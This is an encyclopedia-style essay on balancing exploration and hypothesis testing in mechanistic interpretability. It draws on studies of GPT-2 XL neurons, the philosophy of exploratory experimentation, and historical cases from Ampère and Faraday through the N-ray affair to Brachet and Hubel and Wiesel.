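# Exploratory and hypothesis-driven research in mechanistic interpretability

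## Exploration, hypothesis testing and mechanistic interpretability

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain what neural networks compute by examining their internal parts. Engineers design a training procedure that produces these parts by adjusting millions or billions of numbers until the network performs its task well, but the procedure does not explain what the numbers do. To find out, researchers can explore the network without a specific hypothesis, or they can form a hypothesis about some part of it and test it. They disagree about the right mixture of the two approaches.

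Two 2023 studies of GPT-2 XL show the difference. GPT-2 XL is a language model, which predicts the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. It contains 307,200 neurons, units that each produce a number for every piece of text the model reads. To guess what a neuron does, a researcher can collect the passages on which its number is highest and look for what they have in common. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (OpenAI, 2023) automated this exploration. A stronger model, GPT-4, read sample passages together with the neuron's numbers and wrote a short description, such as "days of the week". GPT-4 then tried to predict the neuron's numbers from the description alone. The description's score was the correlation between the predicted and actual numbers. Over 1,000 neurons got a description that scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority of descriptions scored poorly. OpenAI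 warned that even the good descriptions only described a correlation and could fail on unfamiliar kinds of text.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested 300 of the descriptions that scored 0.8 or more, treating each as a hypothesis. Huang and colleagues checked whether the neuron responded to words that fitted its description in new sentences, and searched a large body of text for anything else that made it respond. The "days of the week" neuron responded to "Wednesday" but not to "Thursday". On average, neurons responded to 64% of the phrases that their descriptions covered, and only half of the phrases that made a neuron respond fell under its description. When Huang and colleagues paired descriptions with neurons at random, the match dropped to zero, so GPT-4's descriptions did capture something real, though a good deal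 less than a score of 0.8 suggests.

The score missed these errors because it was based on ten passages, five with the neuron's highest values and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues consider a neuron that responds only to 2000 but is described as responding to "the years 2000 and 2001". The score can reveal this mistake only if "2001" occurs in one of the five random passages. If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", the chance of that is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%.

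### Parts of a network and methods for studying them

A network's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. They determine how strongly each unit affects the units after it, and they stay the same from one input to the next. Activations are the numbers the network computes for a particular input, so they change with every sentence or image. A neuron adds up its weighted inputs, passes the sum through a simple function, and outputs the result as its activation. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer works on the output of earlier ones. Current language models are mostly transformers, which also contain attention heads that carry information from one position in the text to another. In a transformer, attention heads and layers of neurons all add their results to a shared list of running totals called the residual stream.

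A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally, such as a curve in an image or the topic of a text. Interpretability would be much easier if each neuron represented one feature, but many neurons are polysemantic, which means that they respond to several apparently unrelated things. A popular explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over many neurons. For example, the activations of two neurons can be plotted as a point on a plane, where three features could each have their own direction, 120 degrees apart. If one feature is present alone, only the reading along its direction is positive. If two are present together, both readings are positive but half as strong. The arrangement therefore works well as long as features seldom occur together. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding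 AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, stress that superposition in large language models remains a hypothesis. Polysemantic neurons do not prove it, since they can also appear in networks that have enough neurons to represent each feature separately.

Researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to try to undo superposition. An SAE is a second network trained to rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few items, called features, from a large learned dictionary. The activations h become approximately a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …, where each d is a feature, each a is its strength, and nearly all the a's are zero for any given input. Someone still has to interpret each feature, usually by browsing the inputs on which it is active. The problem that Huang and colleagues found with neurons can therefore recur with SAE features, and Barez and colleagues caution that many of these features may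 be illusory or play no causal part in the model's behaviour.

Newer tests of such labels work like the Wednesday and Thursday test. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026), a language model tests supposed "reasoning" features by writing text that contains no reasoning but might activate them, and paraphrases of real reasoning that might not. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) describes a version for image networks. An image generator draws the concept that a neuron supposedly detects, and the researchers count how many of the pictures strongly activate the neuron.

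To build a probe, a researcher picks a property, such as whether a noun is plural, and trains a simple classifier to read it from the network's activations. Success shows that the activations contain the information, but the researcher has to interfere with the computation to find out whether the network uses it. Ablation means switching a part off, for instance by setting its activation to zero or to its average value, to see which behaviours fail. Activation patching means replacing an internal activation with one from another input to see how the output changes. Huang and colleagues illustrate patching with the prompt "The year after 2023 is". If a neuron carries the year, setting it to the value it takes for "The year after 2000 is" should make the model answer 2001. The tasks in their actual experiments on GPT-2 XL included converting units and naming capital cities, and they found none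 on which changing a single neuron altered the model's behaviour in this way. Changing larger groups of neurons did have effects, but groups selected using GPT-4's descriptions did about as well as random groups on most tasks, with some advantage for neurons related to numbers.

A circuit is a set of connected network parts that researchers think carry out one computation. In a well-known example, a language model continues the sequence "ABABA" with "B" because attention heads work together to find an earlier "A" and the letter that followed it. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, credit the term "mechanistic interpretability" to Chris Olah, who first used it publicly in 2020 in connection with circuits. They find that the term now has a narrow technical sense, which requires a causal claim, and a broad sense, which covers any inspection of a network's internals. Browsing the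 passages that activate a neuron most strongly counts as mechanistic interpretability only in the broad sense.

The field's description of its own method includes both exploration and hypothesis testing. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides the reverse engineering of a network into decomposing it into parts, describing what the parts do, and validating the descriptions. It treats a description as a hypothesis and validation as its test. When a test fails, the fault may lie in the description or in the decomposition, and the researcher has to revise one of them. The scheme does not specify how long to explore before committing to a hypothesis, or what a description is worth before it is tested.

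### The exploratory/confirmatory distinction

Psychologists have argued about those questions for longer, prompted by a replication crisis in which other laboratories could not reproduce many published findings. In *An Agenda for Purely Confirmatory Research* (2012), Eric-Jan Wagenmakers and colleagues argued that much of the trouble arose because psychologists almost never committed to a method of analysis before seeing their data, which left them free to adjust the analysis until it gave the result they wanted. They proposed preregistration, in which researchers make a dated record of a study's hypotheses, measures and decision rules before they see the data. Only the analyses in that record would count as confirmatory. Researchers could still run other analyses if they labeled them exploratory.

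The line is so strict because running many tests makes a false positive likely. A statistical test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false positive, which means finding an effect where none exists. If a researcher runs 20 independent tests where no effect exists, the chance that none gives a false positive is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so the chance of at least one is about 64%. A reader who hears only about the test that found an effect will assume an error rate of 5%.

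Tests on the same data are seldom independent, and overlap between them usually lowers the chance of at least one false positive. But interpretability offers far more than 20 things to test. Someone who checked all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL for a property that none of them had would expect about 15,000 to pass at the 5% level. New text is easy to get for a language model, and retesting those 15,000 on it would leave about 770. A second retest on more new text would leave about 40.

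The psychologist Norbert Kerr had earlier named one way of hiding this problem. In *HARKing* (1998), short for "hypothesizing after the results are known", he defined the practice as presenting a hypothesis formed from the results as if one had held it all along. Kerr suspected that HARKing does more harm than good but conceded that the question was open. It remains open, and *The Costs of HARKing* (Rubin, 2022) disputes the twelve potential harms that Kerr listed.

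Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, describe a version of HARKing that a careful researcher can commit without noticing. The researcher runs only one sensible analysis, but would have run a different, equally sensible one if the data had come out differently. They imagine a study of whether Democrats do better on a maths test when the questions concern health care, and Republicans when the questions concern the military. If the pattern appears only among men, the researcher can explain that men are more ideological. If it appears only among women, the explanation can be that women may be more sensitive to context. The researcher must also choose how to sort people into parties and what to do with independents. The researcher never searches for a significant result, but the theory has many chances to succeed, so the usual 5% limit on false positives no longer holds.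 Gelman and Loken have some sympathy for the reply that a paper should report what was found, whatever was expected, but point out that this gives up the p-value as evidence.

Gelman and Loken say that multiplicity would matter much less with large effects, large samples and little measurement error, and research on neural networks can have all three. A researcher can run a network on a million inputs and record every activation exactly, which makes chance patterns easier to rule out than in a study of a hundred students. The forking paths remain, though, because someone still has to choose the prompts, the layer, the measure of success and the wording of the description. Vague wording can make a description hard to test. Over 30% of OpenAI's neuron descriptions contain the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items", which fits whether or not the neuron responds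 to lasagne.

Preregistration would not fix a vague claim about food unless the record also listed which foods count. Aba Szollosi and Chris Donkin make a similar complaint about the distinction between exploratory and confirmatory research in *Arrested Theory Development* (2021). They argue that psychology's replication problems come mainly from theories flexible enough to explain anything, and that rules about method don't reduce this flexibility. They seem at least half right about interpretability. A precise claim about a neuron is worth testing regardless of when its author thought of it, as long as the test uses new inputs.

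### Exploration as systematic mapping

Wagenmakers and colleagues classify any analysis that is not confirmatory as exploratory. The statistician John Tukey, who wrote *Exploratory Data Analysis* (1977), had thought of exploration as a skill. In *We Need Both Exploratory and Confirmatory*, Tukey (1980) called it an attitude and a flexibility, held that finding the question is often more important than finding the answer, and recommended graphs because "the picture-examining eye is the best finder we have of the wholly unanticipated". Tukey also thought that neither exploration nor confirmation could replace the other. Andrew Gelman goes further in the blog post *“Exploratory data analysis” and “confirmatory data analysis” are the same thing* (2025). Gelman argues that a graph and a significance test are both ways of checking a model, since a pattern in a graph is only surprising to someone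 who expected something else.

In *Toward a More Accurate Notion of Exploratory Research (And Why it Matters)*, Feest and Devezer (2025) draw partly on Tukey's work to argue that the 2012 notion of exploration is both too narrow and too permissive.

Defining exploration as the analysis of existing data is too narrow. Scientists also explore when they build instruments, vary the conditions of an experiment or run simulations, and much of this work draws on theory. The historian Friedrich Steinle called the systematic variation of conditions in search of regularities and concepts "exploratory experimentation". Using only existing data also limits what scientists can explore in practice. Data from an experiment designed to test one hypothesis are shaped by that hypothesis, and if it was a poor one, the data may have little to do with the subject. Reanalysing them explores a small region that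 someone else chose for other reasons.

The exploratory label is too permissive because it lets a researcher run invalid tests, report only the attractive results, and still have the work count as acceptable exploration. Feest and Devezer see no reason to believe that misusing statistics reliably leads to discoveries. They remark that nobody would send a team to the Arctic without a plan or equipment. They add that selective exploration is never as free of theory as it looks, because unstated and therefore unexamined assumptions determine which patterns seem interesting.

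They propose instead that exploration be a planned, systematic mapping of an unknown space. The explorer states the assumptions that guide the search, varies conditions across the whole space, and expects the concepts to change along the way. Following Tukey, they also want ordinary and negative results reported alongside the striking ones. OpenAI's browsing falls short of this standard because the passages with a neuron's highest activations cover only part of its behaviour. A map of the "days of the week" neuron would include all seven days, the months, and words that merely look similar, and would record weak activations as well as strong ones. Such a map would have shown that Thursday was missing before anyone had a hypothesis to test.

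Feest and Devezer argue that their disagreement with Wagenmakers and colleagues is about more than how to define "exploratory", because a purely data-driven search on its own is neither necessary nor sufficient for real exploration. They accept that preregistration can make research more transparent, but deny that a hypothesis needs it to gain support from data. Readers still need the older distinction, however, to judge whether a reported error rate means what it appears to mean. Even a pattern found in a very orderly map needs a test on inputs that were not used to draw the map. Feest and Devezer are also vague about when to stop. They hold that exploration continues until researchers have raised and examined most of the questions about the object, but there are more such questions about a language model than any laboratory has the money to examine.

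### Confirmation bias, illusory findings and wasted effort

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, notice and accept evidence that fits what one already believes. Browsing the passages that activate a neuron most strongly makes this bias more likely. Once a researcher has labeled a neuron "days of the week", each new passage about a Wednesday looks like support, but a passage about a Thursday that fails to activate the neuron won't appear in the list unless someone searches for it. OpenAI found that GPT-4's descriptions scored better after it proposed possible counterexamples and revised the descriptions based on the results. Formal tests are vulnerable too, because whoever writes the test sentences can write easy ones.

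An illusory finding is an explanation that looks convincing but does not describe what the network computes. Even an unbiased researcher can arrive at one by chance, as in the calculation with 20 tests, or by using a method that returns tidy patterns from any network, including one with random weights. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (2024) suggests that researchers ask how likely their method would be to show that a mechanism is absent if it were. For the neuron that responds to 2000 but not to 2001, GPT-4's score had about a 0.5% chance of exposing the error, so a high score was poor evidence that the description was right.

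Research effort is wasted when it yields neither a reliable finding nor a better question. Barez and colleagues note that mechanistic analysis takes researcher time as well as computing power, complicates experiments and slows iteration. Open-ended exploration is usually blamed for wasted effort. OpenAI's procedure was expensive to run, and OpenAI said that most of the neurons it explained well were not very interesting. But a rigorous test can also waste effort if it concerns the wrong thing. Huang and colleagues concluded from their patching results that single neurons are probably the wrong unit for explaining what a model does. If so, a better test of the next neuron description would have assessed the wrong unit more accurately, and researchers would still need exploration to find a better one.

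## Ampère, Faraday and the N-ray affair

Physicists in 1820 also lacked the right units for what they were studying. That July, the Danish physicist Hans Christian Ørsted announced that an electric current in a wire deflects a compass needle. The current came from Alessandro Volta's battery, a stack of zinc and silver discs separated by paperboard soaked in salted or acidified water (Blondel and Benseghir, 2017). Physicists across Europe repeated the experiment without difficulty, but according to *Research Practice, Experiment, and Concept Formation* (Steinle, 2016), they struggled even to describe what they saw.

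Experimenters were used to bodies that attract or repel each other, but a magnetic needle near a current-carrying wire seemed to do neither. It turned crosswise to the wire, one way when the wire ran above it and the other way when the wire ran below. Early reports gave the positions of the battery and the experimenter by compass direction. They often took half a page to describe a battery, a wire and a needle, and even then the description applied only to that one experiment. Steinle argues that nobody can test a hypothesis without reliable terms to state it in, so experiments in such a period have to help produce those terms.

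### Ampère's first three weeks

André-Marie Ampère began studying Ørsted's effect in September 1820. He was a professor of mathematics in Paris, new to electricity and without easy access to a laboratory. Historians had long assumed that theory guided his work from the start, partly because of how he later described it. Steinle reconstructed the first three weeks from notes Ampère made at the time and found that he had no clear research programme until the end of that period.

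One of Ampère's early steps was to remove the effect of the Earth's magnetism on the needle. Both the Earth and a current-carrying wire turn an ordinary compass needle, so it settles somewhere between the directions each would give it alone. Ampère mounted a needle so that it could turn only in a plane at right angles to the Earth's magnetic force, which then could not turn it. This needle settled at a right angle to the wire.

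He also varied the needle's position relative to the wire. With the current flowing north, the north end of the needle swung west when the needle was below the wire and east when it was above, so compass directions gave no general rule. Ampère instead defined directions relative to the current. If a person lay along the wire, facing the needle, with the current entering at the feet and leaving at the head, the north end of the needle would always swing to that person's left. This rule covered all the positions that the early reports had described one by one.

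"Left of the current" makes sense only if the current has a direction, but Ørsted had described a conflict between opposite electricities in the wire. Ampère held the needle near the battery, and it turned there too, as long as the wire joined the battery's two ends. The same rule gave the right direction if the current flowed through the battery from negative to positive and returned through the wire. Ampère therefore treated the battery and wire as a single closed circuit with a current running round it in one direction. He found the rule and this concept together, and they largely depended on each other to be useful.

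Ampère then began testing a hypothesis that a magnet owes its properties to electric currents circling inside it. If so, two wires carrying currents should act on each other with no magnet present. He tested this before the end of September and found that they did. From October he competed with another Paris physicist, Jean-Baptiste Biot, and worked hard on precise measurements, which failed. By 1826 he had a mathematical theory in which tiny elements of current attract or repel each other at a distance, along the straight line between them.

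### Faraday's rotations

Michael Faraday entered the field in 1821, by which time much more had been published. He was a self-taught laboratory assistant at the Royal Institution in London and had use of one of the best-equipped laboratories of the time. He began by writing a survey of others' findings. *Exploratory Experimentation* (Ribe and Steinle, 2002) describes how he then turned to a problem Ampère had left unsolved, the behaviour of a horizontal magnetic needle near a vertical wire.

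Faraday brought the wire up to the needle from different sides. The same end of the needle approached the wire in some positions and retreated in others, which was hard to explain if the wire simply attracted or repelled that pole. The positions made sense if the pole tended to move in a circle around the wire, or the wire around the pole. After many attempts he produced both motions. In one arrangement, a magnet stood upright in a vessel of mercury, and a loosely hung wire dipped into the mercury to complete the circuit. When the current flowed, the wire kept circling the magnet.

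Faraday still had to relate this motion to the known effects of coils, which behave much like bar magnets and appear to attract and repel. He changed the arrangement in small steps. When he used two parallel wires with currents in the same direction, the pole circled faster. When he reversed one of the currents, something like attraction and repulsion appeared midway between the wires, where the two circular motions push the pole the same way. Bending the wire into a loop strengthened the effect, and winding it into a spiral or a helix strengthened it further. A spiral combined with a helix behaved like a bar magnet. Faraday concluded that rotation was the simple effect, and that the attractions and repulsions of a coil were combinations of it.

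In 1831 Faraday spent months on a harder case, the production of electric currents by magnetism. He had wound two coils on an iron ring and connected one to a battery, and a current appeared in the other only when he switched the battery on or off. Moving a magnet near a wire also produced a current, and Faraday varied the shape and strength of the magnet, the thickness of the wire, and the speed and direction of the motion. He tried to state a rule in terms of the magnet's poles, then in terms of the directions of the wire and the magnet, the points of the compass, and the currents that Ampère believed to exist inside magnets. None of these fitted all the results. Then he tried the curves that iron filings form around a magnet, which physicists had long known and regarded as a curiosity. Every result fitted the rule that a current arises when the wire cuts across these curves.

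### Steinle's guidelines and the science of color

Steinle (1997), in *Entering New Fields*, argued that this kind of exploratory experimentation has its own guidelines. The experimenter varies many conditions in turn to find out which affect the result and which are necessary for it, and tries to extract stable rules from the variations, often of the form "if this, then that". When no rule holds, the terms used to state it may be at fault, so the experimenter revises them or invents new ones, as Faraday did with the curves. Elliott (2007), in *Varieties of Exploratory Experimentation in Nanotoxicology*, adds from Steinle's writings that the experimenter looks for an arrangement containing only the necessary conditions, to show the rule as plainly as possible. Faraday's single wire circling a single pole is such an arrangement.

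Ribe and Steinle contrast this approach with Isaac Newton's work on color. Newton passed a beam of sunlight through a prism and saw an oblong band of colors where he might have expected a round spot. He concluded that sunlight is a mixture of rays, each of which bends by its own fixed amount. In the experiment he considered decisive, he passed a narrow part of the band through a second prism, and the rays that had bent most at the first prism bent most again. The Jesuit Anthony Lucas objected with many new experiments that he thought the theory could not explain. Newton told him to try only the decisive experiment, and asked, "where one will do, what need of many?" Newton's student notebook shows that he already had a hypothesis about particles of light when he made early observations with a prism. He reasoned that faster particles would bend less because they spent less time under the prism's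 influence.

A century later, the poet Johann Wolfgang von Goethe needed many experiments. He looked through a prism at painted cards and varied their shapes, sizes, colors and orientation, the angle of the prism and its distance from the card. A jumble of black and white gave colored fringes in no apparent order. When he simplified the picture to a single border between black and white, parallel to the prism's axis, he saw red and yellow fringes with the card one way up and blue and violet fringes with it the other way up. A narrow white strip has both kinds of border close together, so its yellow and blue fringes overlap to make green, producing Newton's spectrum. A narrow black strip gives a different spectrum with magenta in the middle, which Newton's lacks.

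Goethe took the fringes to be basic and Newton's spectrum to be a by-product. He thought this counted against Newton, but Newton's theory that different rays bend by different amounts explains the fringes too. Goethe's rules about borders were nevertheless correct, and modern color systems still include magenta. His case suggests that careful exploration can establish a regularity without revealing much about its cause.

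Ribe and Steinle's third case is the work on color vision that Edwin Land began in the 1950s. Land photographed a scene twice in black and white, once through a filter that passed long wavelengths and once through one that passed short wavelengths. He projected the two pictures on top of each other, the first in red light and the second in ordinary lamplight. Under the accepted theory, viewers should have seen only shades of pink, but they saw nearly all the colors of the original scene. Land ran 22 variations of the experiment, which ruled out gradual adaptation of the eye as the cause and showed that the projectors' brightness made little difference.

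He later used collages of colored paper and adjusted the lighting until a white patch in one collage and a green patch in another sent exactly the same light to the eye. The patches still looked white and green. When observers matched patches against a set of 1,150 color chips, their choices agreed with the share of light each surface reflects, not with the light that reached the eye. Land concluded that the accepted theory held only for spots of light in dark surroundings.

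Newton had worked with one sunbeam in a dark room because he wanted a few clean effects that he could treat mathematically. Ribe and Steinle consider that reasonable. They see the two styles as parts of a spectrum and think the choice between them depends on how developed the field is, what kind of knowledge the researcher wants and how complex the system is. A decisive experiment suits a system with few interacting parts, but researchers studying a system with many, such as a large neural network, have more need to map how the parts interact.

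### What Blondlot saw

In early 1903 René Blondlot, a respected physicist at the University of Nancy, was testing whether X-rays are polarized, meaning that they act differently in different directions around their line of travel. His detector was a tiny electric spark, whose brightness he judged by eye. The spark seemed brighter in one orientation than in another. He then placed a quartz prism in the path of the rays, and judging by the spark, they seemed to bend. X-rays had never bent in a prism, so Blondlot decided he had found a new kind of radiation, which he named N-rays after Nancy.

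Blondlot's collected papers, *"N" Rays* (1905), look a good deal like exploratory experimentation. He varied the source of the rays, the detector and the material in between. He reported that the rays passed through tinfoil, a beech board and a booklet of 21 gold leaves, and that cigarette paper stopped them only when wet. He measured quartz's refractive index for the rays as 2.93 with one lens and 2.942 with another. He also ran a control, in which the spark became brighter when he put the prism in place and faded when he took it away. The English translator recommended the book to beginners who wanted to learn scientific method.

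Many others said they saw the rays. The Spectator (1907) reported 176 original papers on them between 1903 and 1906, and *September 1904*, a short history from the American Physical Society, puts the number in the hundreds, including 26 by Blondlot. Augustin Charpentier, a professor of medical physics at Nancy, reported that rabbits, frogs and the human brain gave off N-rays. Other physicists saw nothing, and believers told them their eyes were not sensitive enough.

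Blondlot's instructions made such failures easy to explain away. The observer had to be passive, avoid looking straight at the light, and view it the way an impressionist painter views a landscape. He wrote that some people never succeeded. In February 1904 he added that N-rays make a surface brighter from the front but dimmer from the side, so showing the effect to an audience would be pointless.

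The American physicist Robert Wood visited the laboratory in September 1904. Hines reprints Wood's letter to *Nature* about the visit in *What Ever Happened to n-Rays?*. Wood could not see the changes in brightness that his hosts pointed out, so he asked them to say when he was blocking the rays with his hand. They never answered correctly, and they reported the screen as alternately bright and dark while his hand stayed still.

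Next they showed Wood how an aluminium prism spread the rays into a spectrum. They located its bright and dark places by moving a faintly glowing line along it, and claimed to distinguish places less than 0.1 millimetres apart, although the slit that let the rays through was 2 or 3 millimetres wide. In the dark room, Wood secretly removed the prism, and his hosts went on finding the spectrum in the same places. He also asked them three times which way round he had set the prism, and they were wrong each time. Someone guessing would get all three wrong one time in eight, so their answers show only that they could not see the spectrum, which was what Wood was testing. Finally, he swapped a steel file, which was supposed to emit N-rays, for a piece of wood of the same size and shape. The observer still said he saw a clock face more clearly when Wood held the piece of wood in front of his eyes.

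APS reports that within months almost nobody believed in N-rays. Dozens of scientists had worked on them for more than a year before Wood spent about three hours on the demonstrations. Blondlot never accepted the result and kept studying N-rays for years.

### Why exploration succeeded in one case and failed in the other

Blondlot varied his conditions about as energetically as Faraday did, so systematic variation alone cannot explain why Faraday succeeded and Blondlot failed. With each new arrangement, Blondlot could again see what he expected to see. His two measurements with different lenses agreed closely, but he made both by eye and knew the first value when he made the second.

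The detectors differed more. Ampère's needle turned through a large angle and Faraday's wire moved in a circle, and a sceptic could see either from across the room. Blondlot relied on barely visible changes in brightness. Human judgment is not itself the problem, since Land also relied on what observers reported seeing. But Land was studying perception, and he measured the light with an instrument. His observers also had to pick one chip out of 1,150, and wishful thinking is less likely to guide that choice than to make someone agree that a spark has become brighter.

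A machine can still produce a biased result if its operator knows the expected answer. Blondlot had photographs in which the spark was brighter with N-rays than without. Wood noticed that the experimenter built up each pair of images from five-second exposures, moving the plate by hand between them, while the spark's brightness fluctuated by about 25%. Holding the plate a fraction of a second longer on one side each time would have been enough to produce the difference. Wood proposed taking a dozen or more photographs through two sealed screens that looked alike, one containing wet paper and the other dry, with a second person choosing the screen and keeping the record. If N-rays did not exist and that person chose each screen by coin toss, the chance of 12 plates all matching the record would be 1 in 4,096.

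Blondlot and Wood each removed a prism, which should have made the effect vanish. It did vanish when Blondlot removed the prism himself, but he knew the prism was gone, so his check could hardly have failed. When Wood removed it secretly, the reported effect remained. Mechanistic interpretability has a close counterpart to Wood's test in the random-network control, in which researchers run the same analysis on a network with random weights.

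Faraday and Blondlot also treated contrary results differently. Faraday gave up four ways of describing the motion of a magnet because each conflicted with some experiment. When observers failed to see N-rays, Blondlot added conditions that observers had to meet. Wood's hosts blamed fatigue for their three wrong answers about the prism.

### Does theory always guide exploration?

Many philosophers of science doubted that experiments could proceed without a theory to guide them. Karl Popper, whom Ribe and Steinle quote, held that theory dominates experimental work from the first plans to the finishing touches in the laboratory. Ampère's experiment seems to support Popper, since Ampère could not have freed his needle from the Earth's influence without knowing a good deal about terrestrial magnetism. Feest and Devezer also deny that exploration is ever free of theory.

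Steinle replies that philosophers have used "theory" for too many different things. Sorting effects into electrical and magnetic ones is a classification, and "the north end swings to the left of the current" is an empirical rule. A theory in his sense proposes something hidden behind the effects, such as Ampère's currents inside magnets. Ampère's knowledge of the Earth's magnetism helped him build the needle, but he could not predict from it which way the wire would turn the needle. This reply is partly convincing, but background knowledge still influenced which conditions seemed worth varying, and an explorer may never vary the one that matters. Elliott says explorations differ in their aim, in how they vary conditions, and in the role theory plays, which seems more accurate than asking whether theory is present.

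Elliott also considers the objection that some researchers described as exploring knew exactly what they were looking for. In 1831, Faraday wanted to get a current from a magnet, much as a toxicologist today wants to find out whether a particle is harmful. Elliott answers that such researchers are still exploring if they don't know when and how the effect occurs.

Exploration is also possible in a field that already has concepts. Franklin (2005) argues in *Exploratory Experiments* that biologists explore because it is efficient when their instruments measure many things at once. The same reasoning applies to language models.

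Another problem is that Steinle's main cases come from the origins of two successful theories, and the N-ray affair shows how similar a failure can look to the researchers involved. This doesn't undermine his central claim, which is only that experiments can be systematic without a theory to direct them. The claim doesn't cover how often such work succeeds.

Even successful exploration did not lead to a single set of concepts. Ampère treated attraction and repulsion between currents as basic and derived the behaviour of magnets from them. Faraday treated the rotation as basic and derived attraction and repulsion from that, and his lines of force excluded action at a distance. Both had started from Ørsted's needle experiment, and each knew at least some of the other's work. Most of Faraday's contemporaries found his concepts nearly unintelligible until James Clerk Maxwell began to express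 them mathematically in the late 1850s. Physicists argued over the rival theories for much of the rest of the century.

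## Brachet's cells, Hubel and Wiesel's neurons and the candidate genes for depression

Unlike Ampère and Faraday, biologists often need a stain, an electrode or a statistical test to see anything, so when they explore, they must also find out what the tool is actually detecting.

### Brachet and the two nucleic acids

When Jean Brachet joined a Brussels embryology laboratory in 1927, textbooks said that animal cells contained one nucleic acid, now called DNA, and plant cells contained another, now called RNA. Nobody knew what either did, and chemists thought the molecules were too small to have a genetic function. Brachet (1987), in *Reminiscences about nucleic acid cytochemistry and biochemistry*, recalled that his supervisor, Albert Dalcq, asked him to locate DNA in growing egg cells, using a recent stain that turned it violet.

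Embryologists disagreed about where a dividing egg gets the DNA for its new nuclei. Some thought the egg makes it, and others thought the egg draws on a store in the cytoplasm, the part of the cell outside the nucleus. Brachet saw no such store. In dividing sea urchin eggs, the violet stain deepened as the nuclei multiplied, which suggested that the egg was making DNA. But chemists had found that the total amount of purines, components of both DNA and RNA, barely changed as the embryo developed. They also distrusted the stain because it could react with certain fats.

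In 1931 Brachet measured the DNA chemically and got the same result as with the stain. He then repeated the purine measurements and found that the chemists were right too. He could think of only one explanation for both results, that the eggs started with a large amount of the "plant" nucleic acid. He checked this by measuring pentose, the type of sugar found in RNA, with a method designed for analysing straw, and found plenty in the eggs.

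This satisfied the chemists, but Dalcq wanted to see the RNA under a microscope. Brachet found an old mixture of two dyes and suspected that one of them, pyronine, stained RNA. To test this, he had to remove the RNA from a slice of tissue and see whether the staining disappeared. The available enzymes were too impure for this until a chemist crystallized ribonuclease, which breaks down RNA but not DNA. With ribonuclease, the staining disappeared, which showed that pyronine did stain RNA. Wood's removal of the prism from the N-ray apparatus was a similar test, but in that case the reported signal remained.

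Brachet then stained many kinds of animal tissue and unexpectedly found that cells that made more protein contained more RNA. In the pancreas, for example, the part that produces large amounts of digestive enzymes, which are proteins, stained much more strongly than the part that produces small quantities of hormones. Chemical measurements showed the same correlation. Torbjörn Caspersson in Stockholm found it independently by measuring how much ultraviolet light different parts of a cell absorbed, and both men published in 1941.

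The philosopher Richard Burian called Brachet's work exploratory experimentation in *Exploratory Experimentation and the Role of Histochemical Techniques* (1997). In *The Dilemma of Case Studies Resolved*, Burian adds that no theory about the distribution of nucleic acids shaped Brachet's early research, and that Brachet made progress by adapting new techniques for following substances through cells. By 1952, a year before James Watson and Francis Crick published the structure of DNA, Brachet had strong evidence that DNA stays in the nucleus, that RNA leaves it, and that proteins form on ribosomes, which are particles made of RNA and protein.

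Burian's description suits the pancreas better than the sea urchin eggs. With the eggs, Brachet was choosing between two published theories, and he predicted that they contained RNA before measuring it. Thomas writes in *Molecular Genetics Under an Embryologist's Microscope* that Brachet believed from the start that chemistry would explain how embryos develop, and this belief also guided him. But nothing in the dispute about the eggs suggested that RNA was connected to protein synthesis, and Brachet came across that connection only because he stained so many tissues.

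Brachet saw that RNA decreased in young embryos as DNA increased, and from this correlation he first supposed that cells use RNA to make DNA. By 1952 the evidence suggested instead that RNA forms under the influence of DNA. Staining also could not show how RNA helps to make proteins. Many biochemists believed that cells build proteins by reversing the reactions that break them down, and Brachet credited later biochemists, biophysicists and geneticists with working out the actual mechanism.

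### Hubel and Wiesel's glass slide

David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel began working together in 1958 in Stephen Kuffler's laboratory at Johns Hopkins University. Kuffler had studied the cells that carry signals out of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Each cell has a receptive field, the small region in which light affects its activity. Kuffler had found that light in the middle of this region excites the cell and light in the surrounding ring inhibits it, or the other way round. Hubel (1981) recalled in *Evolution of Ideas on the Primary Visual Cortex, 1955-1978* that he and Wiesel simply planned to extend this work to the brain. They would shine small spots of light on a cat's retina to map the receptive fields of cells in the visual cortex, which processes signals from the eyes.

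The cells Hubel and Wiesel recorded from hardly responded for about a month. The two were projecting spots into the eye of an anaesthetized cat through a modified ophthalmoscope, an instrument for looking at the retina. They made bright spots with a metal plate that had a hole in it, and dark spots with a glass slide that had a black dot glued to it. One unusually stable recording lasted nine hours. They got nowhere for the first three or four hours, then the cell "went off like a machine gun" as they were inserting the glass slide.

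The cell was responding to the edge of the glass slide, not to the dot. The edge cast a faint, straight shadow on the retina, and the cell responded only when the shadow lay within a narrow range of angles. At the age of 97, Wiesel recalled in Nautilus' *The Accident That Led to Machines That Can See* that the cell failed to respond when he and Hubel tried to repeat the result, and that they discovered the cause by changing the angle of the slide's edge.

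Until then they had tested cells only with spots and rings, and a cell that responds best to lines can barely react to those. Longer testing with the same stimuli might not have helped. Researchers who interpret an artificial neuron from a fixed collection of texts run a similar risk, because the collection may not contain what the neuron responds to most strongly.

Hubel and Wiesel spent months making sure that the effect was not an optical artifact. The cat's eye might have been distorting the image, much as squinting at a street light makes a person see vertical rays that are not there. But several cells recorded one after another along the same electrode track preferred different angles, which Hubel thought should have convinced anyone that the effect was real. A distortion in the eye would presumably have favored the same angle for all of them.

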